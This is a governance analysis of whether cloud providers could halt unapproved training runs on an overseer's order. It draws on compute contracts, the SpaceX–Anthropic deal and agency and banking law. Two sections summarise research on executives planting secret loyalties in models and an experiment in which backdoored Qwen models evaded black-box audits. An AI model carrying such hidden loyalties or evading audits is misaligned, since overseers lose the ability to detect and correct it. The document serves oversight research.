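# Who can instruct a cloud provider to enforce an AI lab's own training policy

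## The problem and the parties

An AI lab's training policy is its written rules on which training runs may take place, with what data and aims, and who must approve them. A policy might rule out certain kinds of data or require a second signature before a large run starts. During training, a model acquires its abilities and habits of behaviour, and training a large model can use thousands of specialised chips for days or months. The lab's own staff normally apply the policy.

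As of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing capacity from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. A company that owns or operates computers and rents them to a lab is the lab's provider. Labs have few providers to choose from, since Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI divisions presumably run mostly on their parent companies' chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, though Meta has also signed deals to rent. Because the lab and its main provider belong to the same corporate group in these cases, most of what follows about independent providers does not apply to them.

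A lab might ask its cloud provider to enforce the lab's own training policy because a provider that is a separate firm can turn the machines off, and its engineers, unlike the lab's compliance staff, do not work for the lab's chief executive. But the provider takes instructions from its customer, and those instructions come from the lab's leadership, the executives who in practice give orders in the lab's name. To the provider, an order from the chief executive for a forbidden run looks like any other order. The scheme therefore needs an overseer, a person or body other than the leadership whose job is to see that the lab keeps its training policy. It also needs the provider to act on the overseer's stop instruction, an order to refuse, pause or freeze a stated job or account.

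Anthropic's case suggests why few labs would let a cloud provider decide whether to halt their training. Its main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are also its investors, customers and competitors, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026), which draws on the company's share prospectus. In the prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that these suppliers might put their own computing needs first, or learn things about its business that help them compete. Giving a rival discretion to halt Anthropic's training would make this conflict of interest worse. Providers also have a financial incentive never to halt training. An amended filing of November 10 put Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). A provider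 with revenue on that scale at stake has little reason to quarrel with the people who sign the contracts. Both considerations favour having the provider carry out someone else's decision rather than make its own.

A stop instruction that binds one provider may only move the job to another, because Anthropic also rents from SpaceX and has built software that distributes its work among different chips at different cloud companies. Forlini also described a plan, Anthropic Direct, under which the company will in effect set up its own data centers, while outside partners secure the sites and power and manage the buildings. Such a partner would count as a provider here only if it could stop a job, and a firm that only manages the building may have no way to do that except by cutting the power.

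### The threat from leadership

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, argues at length that a lab's own executives are people to guard against. It examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, and much of it concerns secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions trained into a model to serve one person or group. A government official, a senior employee or a foreign adversary might try to have one planted, but Forethought thinks leaders within AI projects are the greatest risk, more because of their positions than their character. A chief executive can demand unrestricted and unmonitored use of the strongest models, citing productivity or legal liability. Senior people influence which projects get computing power. As AI systems take over AI research, a leader needs fewer human colleagues to carry out a training run, so fewer people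 can notice it or refuse to take part. A model with a secret loyalty could then help plant the same loyalty in its successors, including systems that the lab later sells to governments and armies.

In April 2025, Forethought judged that planting a secret loyalty in a prominent model without anyone noticing would still be very difficult, because such training took a great deal of technical work. It did not say that anyone had done this. It argues that automated research will remove the obstacle, so the threat grows as a lab hands more of its training work to AI systems. Even if coups seem far-fetched, there is a smaller worry that an executive has both the access and the authority to order training that serves the executive, and the people whose job is to object ultimately report to that executive.

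Forethought recommends information security inside labs that is "robust against senior executives". It concedes that a powerful leader could dismantle many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but excepts some that no one can remove alone, such as technically enforced terms of service and government oversight. A cloud provider that must obey an overseer could be another such safeguard, but only if the lab's leadership could not cancel or rewrite the arrangement on its own.

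### Checking the model afterwards

An easier course might be to let training go ahead and examine the finished model. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested how well that works. They altered Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an openly available language model, at three sizes (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Each altered version favoured one politician, but only when a user held extreme views that would help that politician if acted on. It then encouraged the user to act, and otherwise behaved as an ordinary assistant. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met the condition. It appeared in at most 1 in 40 conversations when the condition was absent, and at most 1 in 100 when the conversation concerned a different politician.

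The auditors had black-box access: they could prompt the models and read the output but could not inspect the internals. They used five fixed techniques, ranging from direct questions about the model's loyalties to writing the first words of its answer for it, and collected 30 responses for each combination of technique, model and level of prior knowledge. Auditors who knew only that models can have hidden objectives, or secret loyalties, detected nothing with any technique on any model. They still detected nothing when they knew the condition that triggered the loyalty. When they knew which politician the model favoured, the highest detection rate was 17%, from direct questioning of the 7-billion-parameter model, and many other combinations stayed at zero. Petri, an automated agent that conducts whole audit conversations, did no better at these levels of knowledge.

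At the fifth level, the auditors knew both the politician and the condition, so they were closer to confirming a suspicion than to discovering anything. Petri's conversations then elicited the behaviour in 40 to 50% of runs across the three model sizes. Even this result was unclear, because the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of runs before anyone had altered it.

When a chief executive is the suspect, auditors might have a very good guess about whom the model serves. The fourth level, where auditors know this, is therefore arguably the realistic one here, and 17% is still poor. Lamerton and Roger suggest that auditors could work through lists of plausible beneficiaries and plausible conditions, comparing the model's behaviour in each pairing with matched controls. Suspecting only a few executives would shorten the first list, but the list of conditions would remain long,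 and every pairing needs its own batch of audits.

The experiment was limited by its small samples and by models that are small by current standards. The loyalties also triggered less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the prepared tests, so some audits failed because the model did nothing wrong during them. A better-made loyalty might be detected more often, or it might not. No one examined the models' internals, and Lamerton and Roger expect that methods with access to them may do better.

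Checks on the training data did better. The researchers had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read 100 randomly chosen transcripts from each set of training data and rate how worrying they were. In a set where one example in eight was tainted, five of the seven transcripts with the highest rating were tainted. Where only one in 32 was tainted, one of the three highest-rated transcripts was, which is still enough to start an investigation. The paper acknowledges that a more sophisticated attacker might write data that pass such a check. But the comparison favours looking at training while the evidence exists, and whoever controls the run holds that evidence. An executive who has ordered a forbidden run can also order the data deleted. This is the best reason to guard the run itself, and it makes preserving records nearly as valuable as being able to stop a job.

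### The 2024 proposal and its missing instructor

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) had already proposed, in *Governing Through the Cloud*, that cloud providers take on four roles in AI regulation. As securers, they would protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they would hold high-level information about who used how much computing, much of which they already collect for billing. As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and whether their activity matches what they have declared. As enforcers, they would restrict or cut off customers who break the rules. The precedents were airlines, which check passengers' identities and refuse boarding, and banks, which must keep records and block illicit payments.

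Enforcement in this scheme varies in severity. A provider might withhold chips until a developer proves that it has the necessary approval, slow a customer's access, switch off one workload, or close the account. Heim and colleagues rated account closure as highly feasible because providers already do it, but a provider that cannot see a customer's code and data generally cannot tell what data a run uses. Heim and colleagues also insisted on keeping verification and enforcement separate, because a provider can act on information from others, such as a law enforcement agency. The same reasoning applies well to a lab's own policy, since the provider does not have to detect a breach if an overseer can detect it and has the right to tell the provider.

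The proposal is no longer current, at least in its American form. Its case study was Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which called for providers to report foreign customers who trained very large models. To carry this out, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Department of Commerce, proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to collect identifying information about customers (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*). President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025 (*Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). An archive of AI policy documents that collected the rule's text in March 2025 still listed it as a proposal. Even while the order stood, Heim and colleagues noted, it gave the government no explicit authority to make a provider stop a training run because the resulting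 model might be dangerous, and its enforcement powers did not extend to domestic customers.

A new order of the same kind would not close a deeper gap, which is that nobody fills the regulator's role when the rule is the lab's own training policy. In the 2024 scheme, a regulator makes the rules and the AI company has to follow them, with the provider in between. Heim and colleagues also allow for a provider that enforces its own terms of service. In either case, the instruction comes from somebody other than the customer. With a training policy, the lab writes the rule and is also the party that might break it. Heim and colleagues mention in passing that verification could support adherence to company policies, but they do not say who would give the order. Where providers and labs share financial ties, they saw "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" and called for additional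 outside scrutiny.

### An unapproved run

Suppose a lab's training policy requires a safety committee's recorded approval for any run above 10,000 chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. The chief executive orders a run on 2,048 chips for 24 hours without that approval. The run would use 49,152 chip-hours, nearly five times the threshold.

This run is tiny by the standards of national regulation. On Heim and colleagues' figures, the reporting threshold in the 2023 order corresponded to around 60,000 leading chips of the time running for 90 days. That is about 130 million chip-hours, some 2,600 times as much as this run uses. A lab's own policy can cover runs that no government has shown an interest in. The run is also short, passing 10,000 chip-hours a little under five hours after it starts and finishing by the next day.

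The provider could respond in three ways. It could refuse the job, or pause it if it has begun. It could preserve records of the time of the order, the account that placed it and the number of chips, and perhaps also the stored data and saved copies of the model, even if the customer asks for their deletion. Or it could disclose some of this to the overseer.

These acts do different amounts of harm if the overseer is wrong. Suppose the committee had given its approval but somebody misfiled it. A refusal would then delay the lab's use of chips it is paying for, and preservation would take up some storage. Disclosure, however, may irreversibly give an outsider the lab's most valuable secrets. Heim and colleagues similarly distinguished keeping records from reporting them. They thought that in many cases a provider should hold information internally and release it only when existing law requires.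 A right to one of the three acts should not be read as a right to the others, and if a contract only obliges the provider to "cooperate" with an overseer, the provider can't tell which of them it has promised.

They also differ in timing. If the committee learns of the run on the second day, it is too late to refuse it, but a preservation order might still save the training data that someone could use to work out what the run was for.

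Suppose the committee acts quickly, and its chair writes to the provider in the third hour to ask it to pause the job. The provider now has a valid order from its customer's account and a letter from someone it doesn't know. The chair may have no authority to give the provider orders, and the committee may lack standing, the legal position that would let it enforce a right in court if the provider ignored the letter. Meanwhile the job is still running, and the chief executive's order is the only one the provider has clearly agreed to follow.

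## Reading today's contracts: whose instructions count

Whether the provider may act on the committee chair's letter depends first on its contract with the lab. Such contracts are usually confidential, but the cloud company CoreWeave has filed two of them with the US securities regulator. The more revealing one is its May 2025 *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, under which CoreWeave supplies "bare metal", meaning whole machines on which OpenAI runs its own software. CoreWeave removed some figures and passages before filing, and the filing lists the exhibits without attaching them, including one that matters a good deal here.

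### Who speaks for the customer

The customer is OpenAI OpCo, LLC, but the main text doesn't list the people who may act for it. CoreWeave sends notices to whatever email address OpenAI has designated in its account. OpenAI is responsible for everything that happens on the account, whoever does it, including unauthorised access, unless CoreWeave caused that access by breaching its own security standards. These clauses determine who bears the loss, not who holds authority inside OpenAI. In practice, though, they give CoreWeave little reason to ask whether the person using the account had permission.

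Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed for the company on May 7, 2025, and Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, signed the next day. Section 10(d) requires the two chief executives to work out together any disagreement about how hard CoreWeave must try to resell OpenAI's servers after a termination. So the person a training policy most needs to restrain is also the person CoreWeave knows as OpenAI's representative. The published text mentions no board committee or outside body.

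Under section 13(j), neither company is the other's agent, so CoreWeave has not taken on an agent's duty to look after its customer's interests. That duty might include questioning an order that harms the customer. General law may still give CoreWeave some room to doubt an executive's order, but the contract does not add to it.

CoreWeave has not promised anyone that it will stop forbidden runs, so an overseer has no such promise to enforce. If CoreWeave added one to the contract, an overseer might be able to enforce it as a third-party beneficiary, someone who has not signed a contract but may enforce a promise in it. The contract neither grants outsiders that status nor rules it out, so New York law, which governs the contract, would decide.

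A parent company has one other way to gain a say, which is to sign an order form itself. Any entity with more than half the votes in OpenAI OpCo counts as an affiliate, and an affiliate that signs an order form is bound as if it were an original party. But the parent would then be a customer only for the machines it had ordered, with no evident say over anyone else's.

### When the provider may stop

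Section 2(d) begins with a ban. CoreWeave may not suspend OpenAI's access at any time or for any reason, except on these grounds:

- a law enforcement order, subpoena or injunction that expressly requires it
- a legally binding demand from an agency that regulates CoreWeave or its affiliates
- an outage that both companies have planned
- an event beyond CoreWeave's control, such as a war or a power failure
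- non-payment of undisputed fees, under section 11(a)
- a request from the customer, under the security standards in Exhibit E

CoreWeave's grounds for suspending service don't include a breach of OpenAI's training policy or a request from anyone other than OpenAI. An overseer could in principle use the injunction ground without changing the contract, but it would need standing to seek the injunction and a judge willing to act within hours. A board that controls the lab's money might be able to trigger a suspension by withholding payment, but CoreWeave would first have to give notice and wait a set period, and a short training run would finish before then.

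Even when CoreWeave is permitted to suspend service, its duties to OpenAI would help a suspect executive. CoreWeave must tell OpenAI immediately, unless the law forbids it, and share all the information it has about the cause. It must use its best efforts to restart the service. If a court order caused the suspension, CoreWeave must cooperate with OpenAI's reasonable requests for help in challenging it. OpenAI generally does not pay for the lost time, so CoreWeave loses income while the machines are off.

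Suspension at the customer's request is the most promising ground, because both companies have already agreed that CoreWeave will switch off the service when an authorized person asks. Exhibit E, one of the exhibits CoreWeave did not publish, may name that person or may allow any request that comes from the account. An overseer who wants to know what authority it has today should first ask the lab for this exhibit, and will need the lab's cooperation because the contract's terms are confidential.

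The companies could amend Exhibit E to name the overseer. Under section 13(e), exhibits and addenda prevail over the main text, so the amendment would override the ban in section 2(d). But an order form, the document by which OpenAI orders particular machines, prevails over the exhibits, so the leadership could override the overseer's right by signing a new order form that contradicts it. Sending CoreWeave a copy of the training policy would not help either, because under the same section CoreWeave is not bound by terms in OpenAI's correspondence.

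The overseer also could not make a private deal with CoreWeave. In section 7(b)(iii), CoreWeave warrants that its services are free of restrictions on OpenAI's permitted use of them. A promise to halt OpenAI's work at an outsider's request seems to conflict with that warranty, and acting on the promise would still breach section 2(d). Any real right to stop the work therefore needs OpenAI's signature as well.

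### What the provider may see, keep and pass on

Under section 4(a), CoreWeave may not access, use or share the data that OpenAI puts on the machines unless the law or an official demand requires it, and then only after written notice to OpenAI. Under section 4(d), CoreWeave has no obligation "(or right)" to assess the data for material subject to specific legal requirements. It may collect statistics about its own performance, such as uptime, error rates and capacity use, but under section 4(i) these must not be enough to reveal OpenAI's data or confidential information.

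Capacity figures might show that 2,048 chips were busy for a day, but not whether they were training a model or answering customers' questions. Even if an overseer handles detection, a provider that sees so little of the work can't confirm the overseer's report, so it has to trust it or ask the lab.

The contract works against preserving evidence. Section 4(f) commits CoreWeave to a "zero retention policy" for OpenAI's data, subject to the law, with the details again in the unpublished security standards. CoreWeave must preserve records after a security incident, which covers confidential information being lost or reaching an unauthorised party. But an OpenAI executive who used the company's own data and account for a training run that a committee did not approve would not obviously cause such an incident.

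CoreWeave also may not disclose OpenAI's confidential information to any third party without OpenAI's prior written consent. An outside overseer is plainly a third party, but a committee of OpenAI's own board arguably is not, so CoreWeave might be free to answer the committee's questions. People setting up such a scheme could easily miss this advantage of an internal body, since they are usually looking for independence.

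### Unlawful use, and a promise about the customer's own rules

If OpenAI uses the machines unlawfully or in breach of the acceptable use policy, CoreWeave's only remedy under section 9(c) is an indemnity, which means OpenAI covers the cost of claims that other people bring against CoreWeave. CoreWeave expressly gave up the right to terminate the contract over such use, so it is unlikely that either company meant to let CoreWeave end the contract over a missing committee approval.

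Section 7(a)(viii) supports a narrower argument. OpenAI "continuously represents and warrants" that its performance of the contract will not violate the law, any other contract it has signed, or its own articles of organization or operating agreement. An operating agreement sets out how the owners of a limited liability company want it to be run. If OpenAI's said that no large training run may start without the safety committee's approval, the chief executive's run would violate it, and CoreWeave could say that OpenAI's warranty had become false. A contract between OpenAI and an overseer that contained the same rule would support the same argument. An ordinary training policy, which management adopts and can change, would not support it.

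This warranty is a weak basis for enforcement. OpenAI's lawyers would argue that it covers OpenAI's performance of the contract, mainly paying and following the restrictions, and that starting a job on rented machines is merely using them. OpenAI also gave the warranty to CoreWeave, so the overseer can't invoke it. A false warranty isn't grounds for suspension either. At most, CoreWeave could treat it as a material breach, give notice, and wait out a cure period, which may be extended if OpenAI is trying to fix the problem, before terminating. Section 10(e) would then normally require CoreWeave to keep providing the service for a transition period.

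The warranty does give a provider a respectable reason to ask questions. A provider that had received the chair's letter could ask OpenAI in writing whether the warranty was still true, without breaching anything. Asking might be useful if the question went to OpenAI's general counsel or board, but much less so if it went to the address in the account.

### The unapproved run under this contract

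CoreWeave might never receive an order for the chief executive's run that it could refuse. Under the contract, OpenAI can reserve machines for its exclusive use, and its engineers can then start jobs on them without asking anyone outside the company. After three hours the run would have used 6,144 chip-hours, below the policy's threshold of 10,000, so a provider watching the capacity figures would not yet see a breach even if it knew the rule.

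If the chair's letter counts as a formal notice, section 13(f) treats CoreWeave as receiving it 24 hours after the chair sent it. That would be in the 27th hour after the run began, when the 24-hour run is already over.

Suppose that CoreWeave's staff read the letter at once and want to help. They may pause the machines if the letter is a customer's request under Exhibit E. If it isn't, a pause breaches section 2(d). The contract caps most damages and excludes lost revenue, but neither limit applies to willful misconduct, and OpenAI could argue that a deliberate shutdown outside the permitted grounds is willful misconduct. A New York court would have to decide whether that includes a shutdown in good faith, and few providers would take the risk. A cautious lawyer at CoreWeave would probably advise forwarding the letter to OpenAI and doing nothing else. The letter would go to the account's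 designated address, and possibly to the people who ordered the run.

On the second day the chair asks CoreWeave to save the training data and the copies of the model. CoreWeave has no right to look at them, its policy is not to keep them, and whoever controls the account can delete them. CoreWeave would still have its own capacity statistics, but if they revealed anything confidential, it would need OpenAI's consent to share them with an outsider.

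### A looser contract, and the standard terms

CoreWeave does not give every customer such protection. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, signed in December 2023, leaves it with more freedom.

| | CoreWeave and OpenAI, 2025 | CoreWeave and Meta, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Only on the listed grounds | At CoreWeave's sole discretion, for emergency maintenance, the security of its or its suppliers' systems, or an official demand; also for non-payment |
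| Use that is unlawful or breaks the acceptable use policy | Indemnity only; CoreWeave may not terminate | A breach; CoreWeave may terminate if it is material and Meta does not cure it |
| Checking customer data for legal problems | No obligation and no right | No obligation |
| Usage statistics | Only on CoreWeave's own performance | CoreWeave may also monitor Meta's use |
| Deletion | Zero retention | Meta may delete during the term; a recovery period follows the contract's end |
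| Which text prevails | Order form, then exhibits, then main text | Order form, then main text, then exhibits |
| When a notice to CoreWeave takes effect | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
| Signed for the customer by | The chief executive | A vice president for infrastructure |

The discretion in the Meta contract is of limited use to an overseer. It lets CoreWeave protect its own network and obey governments, but a forbidden training run would not threaten the network or stop CoreWeave from obeying governments. The termination clause is more relevant, because a forbidden run would breach the contract if Meta's training policy became part of the acceptable use policy. Termination would still be slow, and CoreWeave would decide whether to use it.

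The two contracts show that the suspension clause is negotiable, though two are too few to establish a trend, and Meta bought a broader service than bare metal. OpenAI's contract gives its provider almost no discretion to suspend service. A lab with similar bargaining power could presumably get a clause that made suspension depend on an overseer's judgement instead, if it wanted one.

The Meta contract also requires CoreWeave to handle data according to the contract or "other documented instructions provided by Customer". Under this clause, Meta could give CoreWeave a standing instruction to keep certain records and give them to an overseer. But Meta could presumably withdraw the instruction as easily as it gave it.

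A lab may instead be on the published standard terms of AWS (Amazon's cloud business), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. Someone judging an overseer's position under those terms should first check whether the suspension clause lets the provider suspend on its own judgement, and for what reasons. They should then check whether the clause on account credentials lets the provider treat any order that arrives with valid credentials as the customer's own. An express exclusion of third-party rights would leave an overseer worse off than under the CoreWeave contracts, which don't mention such rights. They should also check whether the provider can change the terms alone, since it could then remove any right that rests on them. For the largest labs, the standard terms are probably only a starting point. Anthropic has individual agreements with all three companies, according to the newsletter writer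 Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

### SpaceX and the claimed right to take the computers back

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent computers from SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Musk wrote on X that SpaceX reserved "the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI took actions that harm humanity. This is the closest a provider has publicly come to claiming the power to stop a leading lab on safety grounds.

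It is unclear whether the power exists. Roytburg (2026) noted in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* that the formal press release did not mention it and that no outsider could tell whether the contract did. SpaceX has not published the contracts. According to the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, SpaceX told the securities regulator in June that it did not have to publish them, partly because either side could leave on 90 days' notice. The terms the two companies described in their filings, as Cape Fear Advisors quotes them, include that exit but no right that depends on harm.

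A term's absence from a filing is not strong evidence that the contract lacks it, though. Later in May, Musk wrote that the deal was a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice after that, and Reuters noted that SpaceX's filing mentioned no such lease. Campbell reported in *Elon Musk’s Very Loud IPO Quiet Period* that SpaceX then updated its prospectus to include the guaranteed period. Musk had been broadly right about one term that the first summary left out, and he could be right about the other.

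If the right does exist, it is a poor model for enforcing a training policy. It concerns what an AI does, so it would not cover a training run whose model had not yet done anything. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumed that Musk would personally decide what counts as harm, and called this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic. A lab has good reason to refuse a rival that discretion. *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026) reports that Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of computing, wrote in May that the company would use these computers for inference, meaning running finished models. If that is still so, reclaiming them would interrupt Anthropic's service to its customers but not its training.

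The 90-day exit is better documented, and the terms have changed since the spring. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that Anthropic was originally to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, nearly $45 billion in all. Anthropic's October 26 prospectus lists payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, and up to $120.5 billion over the whole term. Cape Fear Advisors found that neither side can give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. Its *SpaceX, Adding It Up* reports that SpaceX has a similar contract with Google, which either party may end on 90 days' notice after December 31, 2026.

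An exit right that takes 90 days can't stop the unapproved run, which takes 24 hours, and only the two companies hold that right. Its use is as a threat: a provider that can leave without giving a reason can press a lab to accept oversight, but it can also press for a higher price or take the computers back for its own models. Musk has said openly that SpaceX might need them.

### What a provider stands to lose

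A provider deciding what to do with the chair's letter will also consider how much the account is worth. Sean lists the minimum payments in Anthropic's amended prospectus of November 2, 2026, which Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity: $121.3 billion to Google by July 2033, $110.0 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft by June 2033. Spread evenly, that is about $16.5 billion a year for Google, $11 billion for Amazon and $6.7 billion for Microsoft. In the same amendment, $213.8 billion of Anthropic's total commitments was still conditional or open to termination, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

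The single job is worth almost nothing by comparison. On SpaceX's June terms of $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips, a chip-hour costs roughly $5.27, so the whole unapproved run would bring a provider about $260,000. Chips differ in price, but the fee would be trivial at any plausible price. The provider has more to fear from the effect on the rest of the contract.

That effect depends on whether the stop breaches the contract. Anthropic can cancel its agreement with Amazon only if Amazon commits a material breach and fails to cure it. If Amazon halted a job with no right to do so and kept it halted, Anthropic could get out of whatever remained of the $110 billion. Amazon could ignore the overseer's letter without penalty, since it has no known duty to the overseer. A pause of a few hours is less risky for Amazon, because it could probably cure the breach by switching the machines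 back on. As shareholders, Amazon and Google also stand to gain especially from Anthropic's stock market listing, according to Fortune (2026).

SpaceX has more to lose from displeasing a customer. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. From early 2027, Anthropic can give notice to end the contract even if SpaceX hasn't breached it. SpaceX has told the regulator that it could easily find other customers for the capacity, given the shortage. If so, SpaceX would lose less than that share of revenue suggests.

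For Amazon and Google, the same minimum payments can also help an overseer. If Anthropic buys less than it promised, it has to pay the difference, so an angry chief executive can't easily punish either company by taking work elsewhere. A stop that the contract expressly allowed would not be a breach, and the minimum would normally still be due. The large commitments therefore give a provider much less reason to refuse a clause authorising a stop than to refuse an unauthorised stop. The clause would have to specify who pays for the idle machines. Under the CoreWeave contract, OpenAI's fees generally lapse during a suspension, so a provider on those terms would lose income whenever it obeyed an overseer and would have an incentive to refuse.

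## When a provider may doubt an executive's order

CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI gives an overseer almost nothing to rely on, so a provider that doubts an executive's order must turn to the general law of agency, which determines when one person's act binds another. Because a company can act only through people, every order from a lab comes through an agent, meaning someone who acts on the lab's behalf. The provider needs to know whether that person's order binds the lab.

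An executive's order binds the lab if the executive has actual authority, meaning the company has agreed that the executive may give such an order. A board might let the chief executive run the lab day to day but require the safety committee's approval for any training run above 10,000 chip-hours. The unapproved run of 49,152 chip-hours would then be outside the chief executive's actual authority. A policy that the chief executive wrote and can waive doesn't limit that authority. Even without actual authority, the order may still bind the lab through apparent authority. If the company has led an outsider to believe that an executive may give a certain kind of order, and the outsider reasonably relies on that belief, the company can't later deny the executive's authority. Appointing someone to a post that usually carries the power is enough to count as leading outsiders to believe the person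 has it.

Lord Leggatt explained both kinds of authority in the UK Supreme Court's 2023 judgment in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*. He also held that actual authority covers only honest acts in the company's interests, since nobody would knowingly authorise an agent to rob them. So a chief executive can lack actual authority because the board withheld the power, or because the chief executive is using it dishonestly for personal ends. An overseer may be able to show only the first, because a missing approval is much easier to document than a secret loyalty.

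### The indoor-management rule

Outsiders may normally assume that a company has followed its own procedures, a principle lawyers call the indoor-management rule. The classic English case is *Royal British Bank v Turquand* (1856). A bank had lent money to a coal and railway company on a £2,000 bond under the company's seal. The company's registered constitution let the directors borrow only what a shareholders' resolution had authorised, and the company later argued that no proper resolution existed. The court held that the bank could see from the constitution that a resolution would make the loan valid, and could assume that the shareholders had passed one. By the same reasoning, a provider that has read a lab's training policy knows that the committee can authorise a large training run, and may assume that it did.

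Section 40 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 goes further. It protects anyone who deals with a company in good faith by treating the directors' power to bind the company, or to authorise others to do so, as free of any limit in the company's constitution. The outsider need not look for such limits, and knowing that an act exceeds the directors' powers is not by itself bad faith. The section would not cover a limit that the board alone had placed on the chief executive, so the ordinary rules of apparent authority would apply to it. Section 40 protects an outsider who follows an order, but it does not give anyone a right to refuse one.

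American law reaches a similar result, mostly through apparent authority. Courts generally let an outsider assume that a chief executive may do what the company's ordinary business requires, but expect the outsider to take more care over extraordinary acts, such as selling the company's main assets. A day's training on 2,048 chips is very ordinary business for an AI lab. In both countries, then, a training policy does not bind a provider that has no notice of a breach.

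The assumption has to be reasonable, however. Clyde & Co's *Apparent authority post Philipp v Barclays* (2024) describes a disputed share sale, *East Asia v PT Satria*, in which the seller's directors lacked authority. The buyer had reason to doubt them but never asked for evidence that the board had approved the deal, so it could not rely on their apparent authority. An earlier Hong Kong decision had let a bank rely on a chief executive's apparent authority unless the bank knew the executive lacked authority or its belief was dishonest or irrational. In *Philipp*, Lord Leggatt rejected that test in favour of the one from *East Asia*, under which an outsider cannot rely on apparent authority if it fails to make the inquiries a reasonable person would have made.

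### The banking cases

Banks are the closest analogy to cloud providers, because they routinely carry out orders from their customers' agents, and an executive who wants to loot a company usually needs a bank to do it. A bank's basic duty is to obey. If the account is in credit and the order is valid, the bank must pay promptly and may not question whether the payment is wise.

The exception takes its name from *Barclays Bank v Quincecare*, which Mr Justice Steyn decided in 1988. Barclays had agreed to lend a company called Quincecare the money to buy four chemist shops. Quincecare's chairman, Harry Stiller, stole the money by telling the bank to send it to a firm of solicitors, who passed it on to an account in the United States on his instructions. The bank's mandate, its standing authority from the customer, allowed it to act on an order signed by the chairman alone. When Barclays sued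 Quincecare and a guarantor for repayment, the defendants argued that the bank should never have paid. Steyn held that a bank must hold back an order while it is "on inquiry", meaning that it has good reason to think, even without proof, that the person giving the order is trying to steal from the company. The defence failed because nothing in Stiller's history should have made Barclays doubt him.

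In *Singularis v Daiwa*, a customer won its case against an investment bank. Singularis was a Cayman Islands company that managed the personal wealth of Maan Al Sanea, who was its sole shareholder, its chairman and the only person who could sign for its accounts. Its six other directors exercised no influence. Daiwa had lent Singularis money to buy shares, and in June 2009 held about $204 million in cash for it. According to Rosling King's *Dispute Resolution Case Law Update* (2019), Al Sanea had Daiwa send out the money in eight payments between June 12 and July 27. The payments went to other companies in a group he controlled, and Singularis could no longer pay its creditors. The trial judge found that any reasonable banker would have seen obvious signs of fraud.

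A Cayman court put Singularis into liquidation that September, and the liquidators sued Daiwa in July 2014. The UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Singularis Holdings Ltd v Daiwa Capital Markets Europe Ltd* (2019) recounts that the trial judge rejected a claim that Daiwa had dishonestly helped Al Sanea but held it liable for negligence, with damages reduced by 25% for Singularis's own fault, to about $153 million. Daiwa argued that Al Sanea was in effect the company, so the company had defrauded itself. The Supreme Court disagreed, because treating a trusted agent's fraud as the company's own would make the duty worthless where it is most needed. A lab's leadership could expect the same answer if it argued that the chief executive's wishes are the lab's own.

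According to CMS's *Supreme Court unanimously dismisses appeal in Singularis v Daiwa*, Singularis was the only customer to have won on this duty when the Supreme Court ruled. But in 1972, before the duty had its name, a judge had held a bank liable to a rubber company, Karak, for paying a cheque that the company's directors were misusing. Even so, courts have seldom found a bank at fault for obeying an authorised signatory.

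*Philipp* tested whether the duty applied beyond dishonest agents. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, *Philipp (Respondent) v Barclays Bank UK PLC (Appellant)* (2023), criminals tricked Fiona Philipp and her husband in 2018 into sending £700,000 from her account to the United Arab Emirates in two payments. She sued Barclays for failing to stop the payments. She lost her main claim because she had given the orders herself and confirmed each one by telephone, but the court let her continue with a narrower claim that Barclays had been slow to try to recover the money.

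Lord Leggatt kept the *Quincecare* duty but replaced the reasoning behind it. Steyn had seen a conflict between the bank's duty to obey a valid order and its duty of care, and had balanced the two as a matter of policy. Lord Leggatt saw no conflict, because a dishonest agent's order was never the customer's order. The bank can usually rely on the agent's apparent authority until it learns something that would make a reasonable banker check. If it then pays without checking, and the order proves to be unauthorised, it can't charge the payment to the customer's account. The customer can recover that sum without proving that a check would have exposed the fraud.

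The new reasoning helps an overseer because it rests on ordinary agency law rather than a special rule for banks. It also limits the overseer, because agency law can hold an executive to the board's rules but cannot hold a company to promises its board has decided to break. If a lab's whole board honestly approves a run that the training policy forbids, the order really is the lab's own, and the provider is in the same position as Barclays was with Mrs Philipp.

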